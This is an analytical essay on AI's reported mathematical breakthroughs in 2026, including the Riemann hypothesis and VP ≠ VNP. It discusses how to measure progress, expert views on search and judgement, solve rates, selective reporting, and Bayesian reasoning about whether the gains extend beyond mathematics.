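AI approached the problem in two ways before solving it. In August Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude, which a staff member had asked to attempt the hypothesis, had failed but had improved a related result. It raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was reasonable, because there are infinitely many zeros and even a share of 100% would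 allow exceptions.

An AI proof in October showed that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function lies within 3/8 of the critical line, with a real part between 1/8 and 7/8. This was the first fixed limit of its kind. Human experts had worked through the argument by mid-October, which set it apart from other recent AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

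Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November. It also covers the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim for a family of related functions. Alpöge guided much of the work. According to his account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in a simpler setting and then directed the search towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

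The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis. Mathematicians had far more trouble understanding the argument than checking it. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge's attempt to turn it into readable mathematics passed 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it, and that James Maynard, a Fields Medallist, said it could be one of the greatest results in mathematics once people do understand it.

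Two more major results followed within four days. On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 by 20 table, both are sums of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. Under the conjecture, the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) explains, computer scientists have regarded the conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP. The new proofs show that the number of steps needed to compute the permanent of an n by n table must grow faster than any polynomial in n. The best known method needs about 2ⁿ steps, far more than this proven minimum.

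The next day OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two n by n tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and many experts expected that the exponent could eventually be lowered to 2. OpenAI had shown in October that it can be lowered to 9/4, and now proved that it can't go any lower.

### Can the record be plotted as a growth curve?

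AI's progress in mathematics has been fast, but it is hard to decide how to measure it. The obvious choice is a benchmark score. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

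This shows that progress was very fast, but two scores on two versions of a test can't show whether it was exponential or linear. The Tier 4 score was also nearly at its maximum just before the hardest results in the record appeared, so on that test alone, AI's progress in mathematics would have appeared to level off in the autumn of 2026, when AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

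Counting solved problems avoids this maximum, but someone has to decide which problems count. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) says that AI has solved dozens of open problems in the last few months, either alone or by heavily assisting people. OpenAI's October release alone listed 372. Both figures are defensible because they rest on different standards for what makes a problem important, but curves based on them could look quite different.

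The essay also contrasts mathematics with Go, which people can keep playing against each other however strong the machines become. A theorem stays proven, so a cumulative count of solved problems can never fall, and it will show a steep rise after a good year even if progress has since slowed. The number of new solutions per month would be more informative, but it depends on how many good problems remain. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao warns that people are mining them "in a non-renewable fashion". If the supply runs low, monthly solutions will drop even as the models keep improving.

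The number of Erdős problems marked as solved can depend heavily on how much attention people give them. Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month, some of them because old solutions had come to light. AI then helped with around 50 the following winter and early spring. By then, Bloom had added a comment section, which attracted a lively community of solvers, and better models had come out. The count doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed.

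Another option is to weight problems by how long they resisted people.

| Solved | Problem | Posed | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Nesterov's method | 1983 | 42 |
| May 2026 | Unit distance | 1946 | 80 |
| July 2026 | Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | 87 |
| October 2026 | Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 24 |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 167 |
| November 2026 | VP ≠ VNP | 1979 | 47 |
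| November 2026 | Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1969 | 57 |

The ages of the problems show no clear trend, because they mostly reflect when someone posed the question. The Unique Games Conjecture was among the hardest problems in its field but had been open for less time than Nesterov's problem. Adding up the ages is no more informative. Herbst calculates that the problems solved, or possibly solved, within nineteen months had been open for a combined 26,000 years. The Riemann hypothesis accounts for 167 of those years, fewer than four minor problems from the 1970s would add together.

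Mathematicians' use of AI is easier to measure. Epoch AI found that 4% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI in April 2026 and 25% did in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reported that about half disclosed AI contributions by late November. The share grew sixfold in four months, then doubled in the next three. This looks like the start of a logistic curve, as it must because the share can't pass 100%. But the curve tracks adoption rather than the models' ability. Mathematicians might start using a model that hasn't improved for months, or decide not to publish a result that a much better model could now find alone.

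Paper counts have a similar weakness, since they don't measure what the papers are worth. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports that by August the number of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year. The record shows that the hardest problem AI could solve in November 2026 was far harder than the hardest it could solve a year earlier. But it doesn't give a doubling time, so we can't tell whether growth is exponential or has begun to slow.

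### Which ceilings AI has passed

A single result is enough to refute a claim that AI cannot get past a certain level, even without data showing a trend. Several such claims about mathematics have been refuted since 2025.

One view was that language models would be useful for puzzles and routine problems but not for major open ones. Singh held this view, as did most of the audience in the debate that Bubeck remembers. It was still reasonable in early 2026, when Quanta Magazine wrote that no single result so far was a "world-beating breakthrough" and Tao praised the models mainly for picking "low-hanging fruit" from long lists. It stopped being reasonable within a few months, after the unit distance result.

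A second claim was that AI could only combine ideas that people already had. The unit distance proof is compatible with this claim, since the model applied existing tools from one field to another, although nobody had managed to do so before. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence against it. Moshkovitz knew the existing approaches as well as anyone, and she did not recognise either of the standard codes in the one the model built.

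Early in 2026 people could still seriously discuss whether AI would ever solve a Millennium Prize Problem, as Epoch AI did in an interview with Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. By the end of November AI had helped to solve two. Even people who expected this were often wrong about the date. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recounts that a guest at a dinner on 19 November asked him whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that one could no longer be sure of such things, and woke up the next morning to news of one.

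These results don't rule out a limit on what AI can do in mathematics. Four of the seven Millennium problems are still open, including P versus NP, and the model failed at nine out of ten of the roughly 4,000 problems on OpenAI's list. Mukunda's argument that each advance makes the next one harder could still hold in mathematics, but only if the added difficulty starts to slow progress at problems harder than the Riemann hypothesis. The matrix multiplication result makes even that version of the argument harder to defend. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected a proof of any exponent above 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP. Either he misjudged how hard it was, or AI is now solving problems close in difficulty to P versus NP, which most computer scientists would have expected to be solved last.

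## Which mathematical problems AI solves and which it does not

The sceptics name two obstacles: the lack of an easy way to check answers and the breadth of the search. In most fields they occur together, so it is hard to tell which one slows AI down. They can be separated in mathematics, because Lean can check any fully formalised proof, but some proofs take a far broader search to find than others. If AI kept failing at the broadest searches in mathematics, breadth would be an obstacle even where answers can be checked.

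A conjecture of Leonhard Euler's shows how much breadth can vary. Euler thought that four fifth powers could never add up to another fifth power, nor three fourth powers to another fourth power. He was wrong about both. A computer search in 1966 found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

The smallest counterexample to Euler's sum of powers conjecture for fifth powers uses four numbers below 144, and there are only about 18 million ways to choose them. For fourth powers, finding the smallest counterexample means searching more than 10¹⁶ combinations, about 700 million times as many. Yet anyone can check either counterexample with a line of arithmetic. Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that the fourth-power case was settled in 1988 because Noam Elkies found a clever way to make the problem feasible for the computers of the time.

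### Counterexamples and general proofs

A single counterexample refutes a general claim. Someone looking for one can keep guessing, and a wrong guess loses only the time it takes to test. A general proof has to cover every case, and there are usually infinitely many, so testing individual cases is not enough. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* draws this contrast to explain why counterexamples might suit machines.

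In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced ten major results, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models had used counterexamples to settle almost all of the most famous problems they had solved, including the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. But he found it surprisingly hard to define a counterexample.

Gowers rejects the obvious definition of a counterexample, which is that it proves a statement beginning "there is". He compares two theorems with almost the same logical form. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N such that, for every odd number n above N, there are three primes that add up to n. Efim Gluskin proved that there is a positive number c such that, for every n, there are two n-dimensional spaces that differ by at least c · n on a standard measure. Yet everyone would call Vinogradov's result a theorem about all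 large odd numbers, and Gluskin's a construction of examples.

Another definition requires a counterexample to refute something people had good reason to expect. Two of OpenAI's August results hardly meet it. One was the first *non-sofic group*, roughly a system of symmetries that rearrangements of finitely many objects can't approximate. Few experts, if any, strongly believed that no such group existed, and some had proposed ways to build one. The other result was about how many points it takes to guarantee that, when every two are joined by a line in one of k colours, some three are joined in a single colour. For two colours the answer is six. OpenAI proved that the number grows faster than exponentially as k increases. Many people had expected exponential growth, but Gowers, who had once worked on the problem, weakly expected the answer OpenAI found.

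A label that varies from person to person can't explain why a problem would be easy for a machine. But what people believed about the problem may explain why it was still open, as it may have with the unit distance conjecture.

Most proofs also involve searching for an object. To show that a sphere and a ring-shaped surface are really different, a mathematician looks for a quantity that differs between them. To prove a statement for all whole numbers, one step at a time, they may first need to find a stronger statement that is easier to carry from one number to the next. So a tally of counterexamples and proofs wouldn't show which searches AI is good at, even if everyone agreed on how to label each result. It would also leave out failed attempts and treat the two halves of Euler's conjecture as equally hard.

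The pattern has weakened since August. The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP are general statements, and so is a conjecture that AI proved in November, described in Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). It concerns polynomials that have many yes-or-no variables and take values between 0 and 1. Unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it, and how noticeable depends only on the polynomial's degree. The result rules out enormous quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the problem in 2009, and an attempted proof in 2019 was wrong.

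In Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He is replying to the suspicion, which one could hold before November, that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it.

### A nose for progress

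Gowers thinks the better explanation is how models search. They can draw on an enormous amount of mathematics, and they are fast enough to fail many times before they succeed. They should therefore do best on problems where trying enough fairly standard ideas will eventually turn up one that works. Experts' reactions give this some support. Many were amazed by a solution at first, then decided that the approach was not very novel and that a specialist could have found it with the right small hint.

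Models may still lack what Gowers calls a "nose", a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere. Suppose there are ten plausible options at every step, and a mathematician with a good nose can narrow them down to two. A machine without one has five times as many options at each step, so it has 5^d times as many paths to search over d steps. If it is a million times as fast as the mathematician, it keeps up for eight steps (5⁸ is about 390,000) and falls behind at the ninth (5⁹ is about 2 million). To keep up for 20 steps, it would have to be almost 100 million times faster still. Gowers therefore expects any lasting human advantage to be in problems that need searches that are both long and broad.

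He lists eight ways to look for an example. Models should be good at trying standard examples one after another, or at picking an object at random and proving that it probably works. Other methods take more judgement. A mathematician can leave the object undefined, start proving that it has the desired property, and use each difficulty to narrow down what the object must be. They can also make a guess that is bound to fail, work out why it failed and correct it.

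Gowers gives two reasons why models might not develop a nose for promising directions just by getting larger. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models have few examples of promising and unpromising directions to learn from. And a system that can search by brute force has less need to rule out unpromising directions. His own experience with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro fits this. It often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first, but after five such reductions it had made no progress.

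The published results don't establish how wasteful the search is. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours did about a century of continuous work in total, which is consistent with either brute force or a very large team using good judgement.

Knowledge can also take the place of judgement. FrontierMath rates each problem for the background, execution and creativity it demands. Epoch AI found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems rated high for background or execution, while the creativity rating made no difference. GPT-5 showed the same pattern. Litt's explanation is that a person often has to discover the intermediate result a problem needs, whereas a model that has memorised the literature can recall it. Gowers suggests distinguishing knowledge from judgement by testing weaker models that have seen little of the literature. He also suggests penalising dead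 ends during training to see whether models then solve different kinds of problem.

### Gowers's test and the autumn proofs

Gowers thinks models will probably clear this hurdle, perhaps quite soon. He would be confident they had if a model produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find how many points one can choose from an n-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, so that no three lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). The grid has 3ⁿ points. Earlier upper bounds were smaller than 3ⁿ by a factor only slightly larger than n, but the new bound was about 2.76ⁿ. For n = 200, ignoring constants, that factor rose from a few hundred to more than 20 million. The method was unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and other mathematicians rushed to see what else they could do with it.

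More generally, he would look for methods that are new and surprising, hard to stumble on by accident, and natural and beautiful in hindsight. Several proofs since August fit part of this description.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is new but doesn't yet look natural. In messages that Aaronson (2026) published on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Moshkovitz called the proof's code "alien craziness" and said there might still be a proof based on a different code that she considers natural. She wrote this within about a day of the paper's release and could hardly read the paper, so her view may change.

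By contrast, the October result on the Riemann hypothesis needed no new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine, although mathematicians had long expected that any such proof would. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relies on, called it a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Experts could follow it within two weeks, which also suggests that its methods were familiar. An earlier result, Claude's improved bound on the share of zeros on the critical line, may have contained a newer idea. James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed a real new idea and that Claude seemed to have supplied one.

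The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for meeting the whole test, but the hardest to judge. In the accompanying note, Alpöge traces the proof back to an argument that Stepanov used for an analogous problem. Stepanov's argument depends on *multiplicity*, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Studying the primes up to X would require √X links, or a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge writes that this would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, then asks what else the length could have been. His reaction closely matches Gowers's description of something surprising that seems natural in hindsight.

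However, Alpöge works for Anthropic and is describing his own proof, in which he had guided Claude to the right setting. Few others can judge it yet. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that Alpöge has not released the written version, that it has about 60,000 pages, and that he has admitted his figure of 250,000 was a joke. Alpöge expects others to shorten the argument massively.

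De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would reserve the word "proof" for arguments that give people insight. This doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but Gowers's test also requires insight. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) is more impressed. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, he compares the proof to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no expert would have considered.

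Gowers's test is hard to check. First proofs by people are often ugly too, and McBurnett quotes Tao's view that the most valuable step may come later, when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". If people and newer models spend years making the Riemann proof beautiful, it will be hard to tell how much of the beauty was there at the start.

### Litt on building theories

Litt distinguishes between proving results within an existing framework and building a new one. In January 2026 he told Epoch AI that reasoning models could apply well-known techniques very reliably. But he had not yet seen one make an interesting new definition, conjecture a new phenomenon, develop a theory or produce a technique with no real precursor in the literature.

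When mathematicians meet a new kind of object, Litt says, they "make friends with it" by working out examples and special cases until they have some intuition for how it behaves. He can think of ten new notions of "space" from the past ten years. A model could read the papers about them, but he thinks it would have to be trained again to become good at using them.

Litt also expected abilities to stay uneven. Models made real attempts at a problem in combinatorics, but in algebraic geometry they seldom got more than a step or two beyond the literature, despite having more knowledge than any person. He thought research ability has so many dimensions that hardly any mathematician could replace another, and the same may apply to AI. Even a model that regularly produced excellent papers might be weak in some areas. He thought it very likely that AI would have an advantage in many areas of mathematics,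 though not necessarily all, within 15 or 20 years.

AI's uneven results may come partly from differences between the problems. Litt calls many of them "attention-bottlenecked", because perhaps ten people in the world understand the question and none of them has had time for it. In his slides, *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, he says one of the main things AI has added is a vast increase in "semi-expert attention". A lack of attention explains why many of the solved Erdős problems had stayed open, but it hardly explains why the Riemann hypothesis is still unsolved.

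Litt now expects AI to progress faster in mathematics than he once did. In March 2025 he bet, at three-to-one odds, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025 by itself and at a cost comparable to human experts. In the January interview he still put his chance of losing at around 25%, but by February he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He had also predicted in January that AI would not solve a single Millennium problem by itself within ten years, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof proved him wrong in September.

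In Li and Litt's *Daniel Litt* (2026), a conversation published on 1 September, Litt calls the unit distance result impressive but says models still struggle with intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions. Schneier likewise wrote in August, in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, that AI had not yet solved a problem by developing a substantial new conceptual framework.

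The results of October and November make this less of a limit on what AI can prove. In January Litt presumed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require objects and theories that did not exist yet. The October result needed no new concepts, and if the full proof is similar, the hypothesis required less new theory than he thought. Other areas may require more new theory. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, sees "tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's October papers but says they made barely any progress on the general problems of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures that connects number theory with other fields.

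### A 15% speed-up

In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, estimates that language models were speeding up his work by no more than about 15% in August 2026, because the main bottleneck was his own understanding.

Models save him a lot of time on writing code to explore examples, formatting papers and searching the literature. He once suspected that every connected network has an associated natural collection of polynomials whose size matches a certain count. Papers on this would be hard to find by keyword, but a model led him almost straight to the right ones. But these tasks were never a large part of his work. If a task takes up 13% of someone's time and AI reduces that to zero, their research speeds up by only 15%, since 1/0.87 is about 1.15.

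Models are also good at checking whether he has overlooked a simple counterexample or a standard argument. They explain other people's papers badly, either burying the main points in detail or simplifying so much that the summary is wrong. They have not been particularly useful for solving problems. When he asked for a proof using his own method, the answer had four main steps. The first contained an observation he had missed, but the other three relied on plausible claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent days trying to repair them before he found a better argument himself.

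A proof in ordinary language can therefore take a long time to check. A Lean proof would have saved Pixton those days, but many of the questions he asks a model are about side issues, and he isn't sure they are worth asking.

Pixton had made a similar assessment in August 2025, writing that asking a model for a proof did not seem close to being very useful to him. A year later, he thought 2026 was probably the year models had begun to help his understanding more than they hindered it, though only slightly. He wrote both assessments before the October and November results, which don't directly contradict him, because a company that tries thousands of problems can publish its successes, while Pixton needs an answer to the specific question he is working on.

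### Definitions, conjectures and the choice of problem

Many of Pixton's problems require "a good formula" for something instead of a proof or disproof, and models have some trouble with these. For example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n equals n(n + 1)/2. It also equals n² − n(n − 1)/2, which is just as correct but less useful. A program can confirm that both formulas are correct, but it has no simple test for which one is good.

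Much of mathematics outside proof is like this.

| Product | What a program can check | What takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Whether every step is valid | Whether it explains why the theorem is true |
| Formula | Whether it gives the right values | Whether it is simple and revealing |
| Conjecture | Whether it holds in the cases tried | Whether it is worth proving |
| Definition | Whether it makes formal sense | Whether it leads to good mathematics |
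| Choice of problem | Almost nothing | Whether the answer would matter |

The entries on the right can be the hard part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem that he knew was true and straightforward to prove as soon as he thought of it. The difficulty was in sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions and framework that made it easy to express.

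Good questions can also come out of failed attempts. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He took the differences between neighbouring cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), then the differences between those, and so on. The third set of differences were all 6, or 3 × 2 × 1. He found that repeating this process with nth powers eventually gives the constant n!. A checker that graded only his attempt on Fermat's theorem would have given him no credit for this discovery.

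Expert opinion is an unreliable substitute for a check in mathematics. Litt says that if a mathematician is 80% sure how an open problem will turn out, he treats this as only slightly better than chance. For a long time, everyone in his field believed that the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how many rational solutions its equation has, could be arbitrarily large. He thinks a majority may now believe it is bounded. These questions have definite answers, unlike the question of whether a definition is fruitful.

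In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to decide for themselves which mathematics is interesting and worth doing. They could do this however capable AI becomes, so the proposal is about who should be in charge and is not evidence of a limit on AI. The two OpenAI researchers made a claim about ability when they reported that their models had learned to ask good mathematical questions, and that claim counts against Litt's view.

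Litt suggests a better check, which is to wait five years and count how many new results people have proved with an idea. By that standard, the *polynomial method*, a technique that came out of a problem about finite number systems, was a great success. A purely computational solution to a contest problem would score close to zero. For the code in the Unique Games proof, the five years would end in 2031.

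## What mathematical results can and cannot show about a general trend

Both sides of the dispute expect AI to do well in mathematics, so another famous theorem does little to settle who is right.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little. Call the sceptics' position the confined view and their opponents' the general view. The odds in favour of the general view then change as follows:

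odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the general view is right ÷ chance if the confined view is right)

Suppose someone gives even odds to the general view and the confined view. They think AI had a 90% chance of solving famous mathematical problems by now if the general view is right, and an 80% chance if the confined view is right. Success raises the odds in favor of the general view from 1 to 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so their belief in it goes from 50% to 53%. If the chances of success in some hard-to-check field were 70% and 20%, a success there would raise the odds from the same starting point to 3.5 and the belief to 78%.

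| Result | Chance if the general view is right | Chance if the confined view is right | Belief in the general view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in mathematics | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Failure in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Success in a hard-to-check field | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| Failure in a hard-to-check field | 30% | 80% | 27% |

These percentages are only illustrative. Under them, a failure in mathematics would have been more informative than a success, because progress that couldn't reach even the most favourable field could hardly be general. It would take eleven independent successes in mathematics to raise the odds as much as one success in the hard-to-check field. Real successes aren't independent, because a model that has proved one famous conjecture is much more likely to prove another.

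The chances also have to be the ones people would have given beforehand. Frank says mathematics "was always going to be susceptible" to machines that apply formal rules step by step, as chess was. Anyone who already thought so can accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without changing their mind about other fields. Someone who expected breadth of search to prevent AI from solving major open problems might have given success only a 30% chance, in which case their belief in the general view should rise to 75%. But they could also drop the claim about breadth and keep the one about checking.

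### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is unusually useful as evidence because the company said roughly how many problems it had tried. The release has 722 papers on 372 problems, and Leech and colleagues published a tally four days later. The tally's categories overlap, since a counterexample can also be a full solution with a Lean certificate.

| | Share of the 372 | Number |
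|---|---|---|
| Full solution, according to OpenAI | 63% | about 234 |
| Special cases only | 27% | about 100 |
| Complete Lean certificate | 42% | about 156 |
| Counterexample | 21% | 78 |
| Needed repairs | 4% | 14 |
| Withdrawn | 1% | 3 |

The solve rate is about 6%, based on about 234 full solutions to about 4,000 problems. Counting every partial result raises it to 9%, and counting only results with complete Lean certificates lowers it to at most 4%. Few of the results are counterexamples, so most are general proofs.

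Leech and colleagues compare the overall rate with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but don't say which problems that figure covers. A solve rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the problems were. A model that solves 60% of moderately hard problems and 2% of very hard ones would score about 45% on a list where three quarters of the problems are moderately hard, and 6% on a list where only 7% are. The two rates could come from equally good models, or the October model could be the better one. The rates could also differ because of how much computing each attempt used or what OpenAI counted as solved.

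The 372 results are also not independent of each other. One answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results in the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An error in either could invalidate the proof.

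### Chosen problems and unreported failures

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said that evidence about AI's abilities in mathematics had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". According to Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*, his reasons were that companies announce successes but not failures, often don't disclose costs, and leave it unclear how much people helped or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that hardly anyone compares different models on the same problems.

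The problems AI has solved are not a random sample of mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that some of AI's greatest successes have been on Erdős's problems, and that mathematicians are still trying to understand what makes those problems unusual. Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, says many of the solved ones were obscure and needed only a straightforward change to a well-known technique. The unit distance problem was a clear exception, since many mathematicians had written papers on it.

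Tests can also select for problems that are easy to check. Epoch AI's collection FrontierMath: Open Problems includes only problems whose solutions a program can verify, which mostly means finding a concrete object or algorithm. Epoch AI acknowledges in *About FrontierMath* that this excludes many important questions and that AI may be especially good at the kind that remains. Such a test therefore mostly measures AI on the part of mathematics where sceptics would expect it to do best.

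Readers cannot calculate a solve rate when failures go unreported. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced the August results, calls them "a selection" and puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, but does not give the number of attempts. Willison (2026) noticed the omission on the day of the announcement. A month later a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the solve rate 2%. If it had tried 20, the rate would be 50%, and the announcement is consistent with either figure.

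### Compute and the supply of easy problems

More computing power can raise a solve rate without any improvement in the model. Epoch AI's test of 68 difficult Erdős problems, which Bloom chose in advance, gives an idea of how much. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets.

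| Who tried the 68 problems | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 2 (3%) | about $20,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 5 (7%) | over $220,000 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 (25%) | unknown |

Spending eleven times as much brought three more solutions. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which attributes many of the 17 to OpenAI's October release. The rise from 3% to 25% within two months reflects more attempts and larger budgets as well as a newer model, so it may overstate how fast models improved. The rules also changed. Epoch AI accepts only Lean proofs, which can be far longer than ordinary ones. The unit distance proof had 18 pages, and its Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relies on.

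A solve rate can also fall while models improve, because they solve the easier problems first. Suppose a model can solve 20 of 100 problems, a rate of 20%. If a better model is then tested only on the remaining 80 and solves 10, its rate is 12.5%, although it could solve more of the original 100 than the older model. Bloom likewise picked his 68 from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August, after AI had solved dozens of others. Epoch AI plans to leave problems out once their solutions appear in models' training data, and to compare all models, old and new, on the rest.

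### Human help and importance

It can be hard to say how much of a solution came from AI. The Stack reported that in the first round of First Proof, OpenAI's researchers prompted the model during its attempts and didn't keep clear records. In August 2026 a team solved a problem from Epoch AI's collection, which asks whether the symmetries among the solutions of some polynomial equation with rational coefficients are described by M₂₃, a system of about ten million symmetries. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* quotes a team member as saying it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and the AI reasoning.

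Epoch AI first credited that solution to people, because it counted a problem as solved by AI only when AI had clearly supplied the core ideas. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and changed the status of several problems. It suggested counting problems with this label as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. Such a change can raise the count of AI solutions even if no more problems have been solved.

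OpenAI's October results seem to have needed less guidance. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, and says it did not use its standard procedure for the one about the Riemann zeta function. People also chose the problems, so the release is little evidence of whether the model could have found good ones by itself.

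A count of solved problems treats them all as equally important. Epoch AI sorts the problems in its collection into four tiers. A "moderately interesting" problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two teams must have tried to solve it. The solution to a "breakthrough" problem would interest the typical mathematician in any area. These tiers are useful, but nobody can say how many moderately interesting solutions are worth one breakthrough. People can also misjudge a problem's importance in advance. Epoch AI, for example, removed a problem about hypergraphs after deciding it had never met the minimum standard.

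An important problem isn't necessarily a difficult one. OpenAI's release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as most important. That is 18%, about twice the rate at which OpenAI reported any result across all the problems attempted. Perhaps important problems aren't especially hard for AI, or the ranking favours subjects that models are good at.

### Marcus's objection

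The day after the October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's architecture, training or failure rate. He argued that nobody outside the company could therefore tell how well its abilities would extend beyond mathematics. The system might be a real step towards artificial general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers are easy to check.

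If OpenAI built a specialist model by training it on proofs that Lean could check, its success is about equally likely whether AI progress is general or confined to fields where answers can be checked, so it shouldn't change the odds of either view. If a model got better at mathematics without special practice, its success is better evidence that progress is general.

OpenAI disclosed part of what Marcus asked for. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company published statistics on the number of problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning on ten of them. It also says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000. These figures give an approximate failure rate and make an enormous search unlikely for most of the results, but they don't show how OpenAI trained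 the model.

OpenAI has said more about its earlier models. The unit distance result came from a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* says the team behind the 2025 Olympiad result used general reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks instead of formal checkers. This undermines the suggestion that Lean explains everything. But a general-purpose model could still have practised mathematics far more than most other subjects, and neither account covers the October model.

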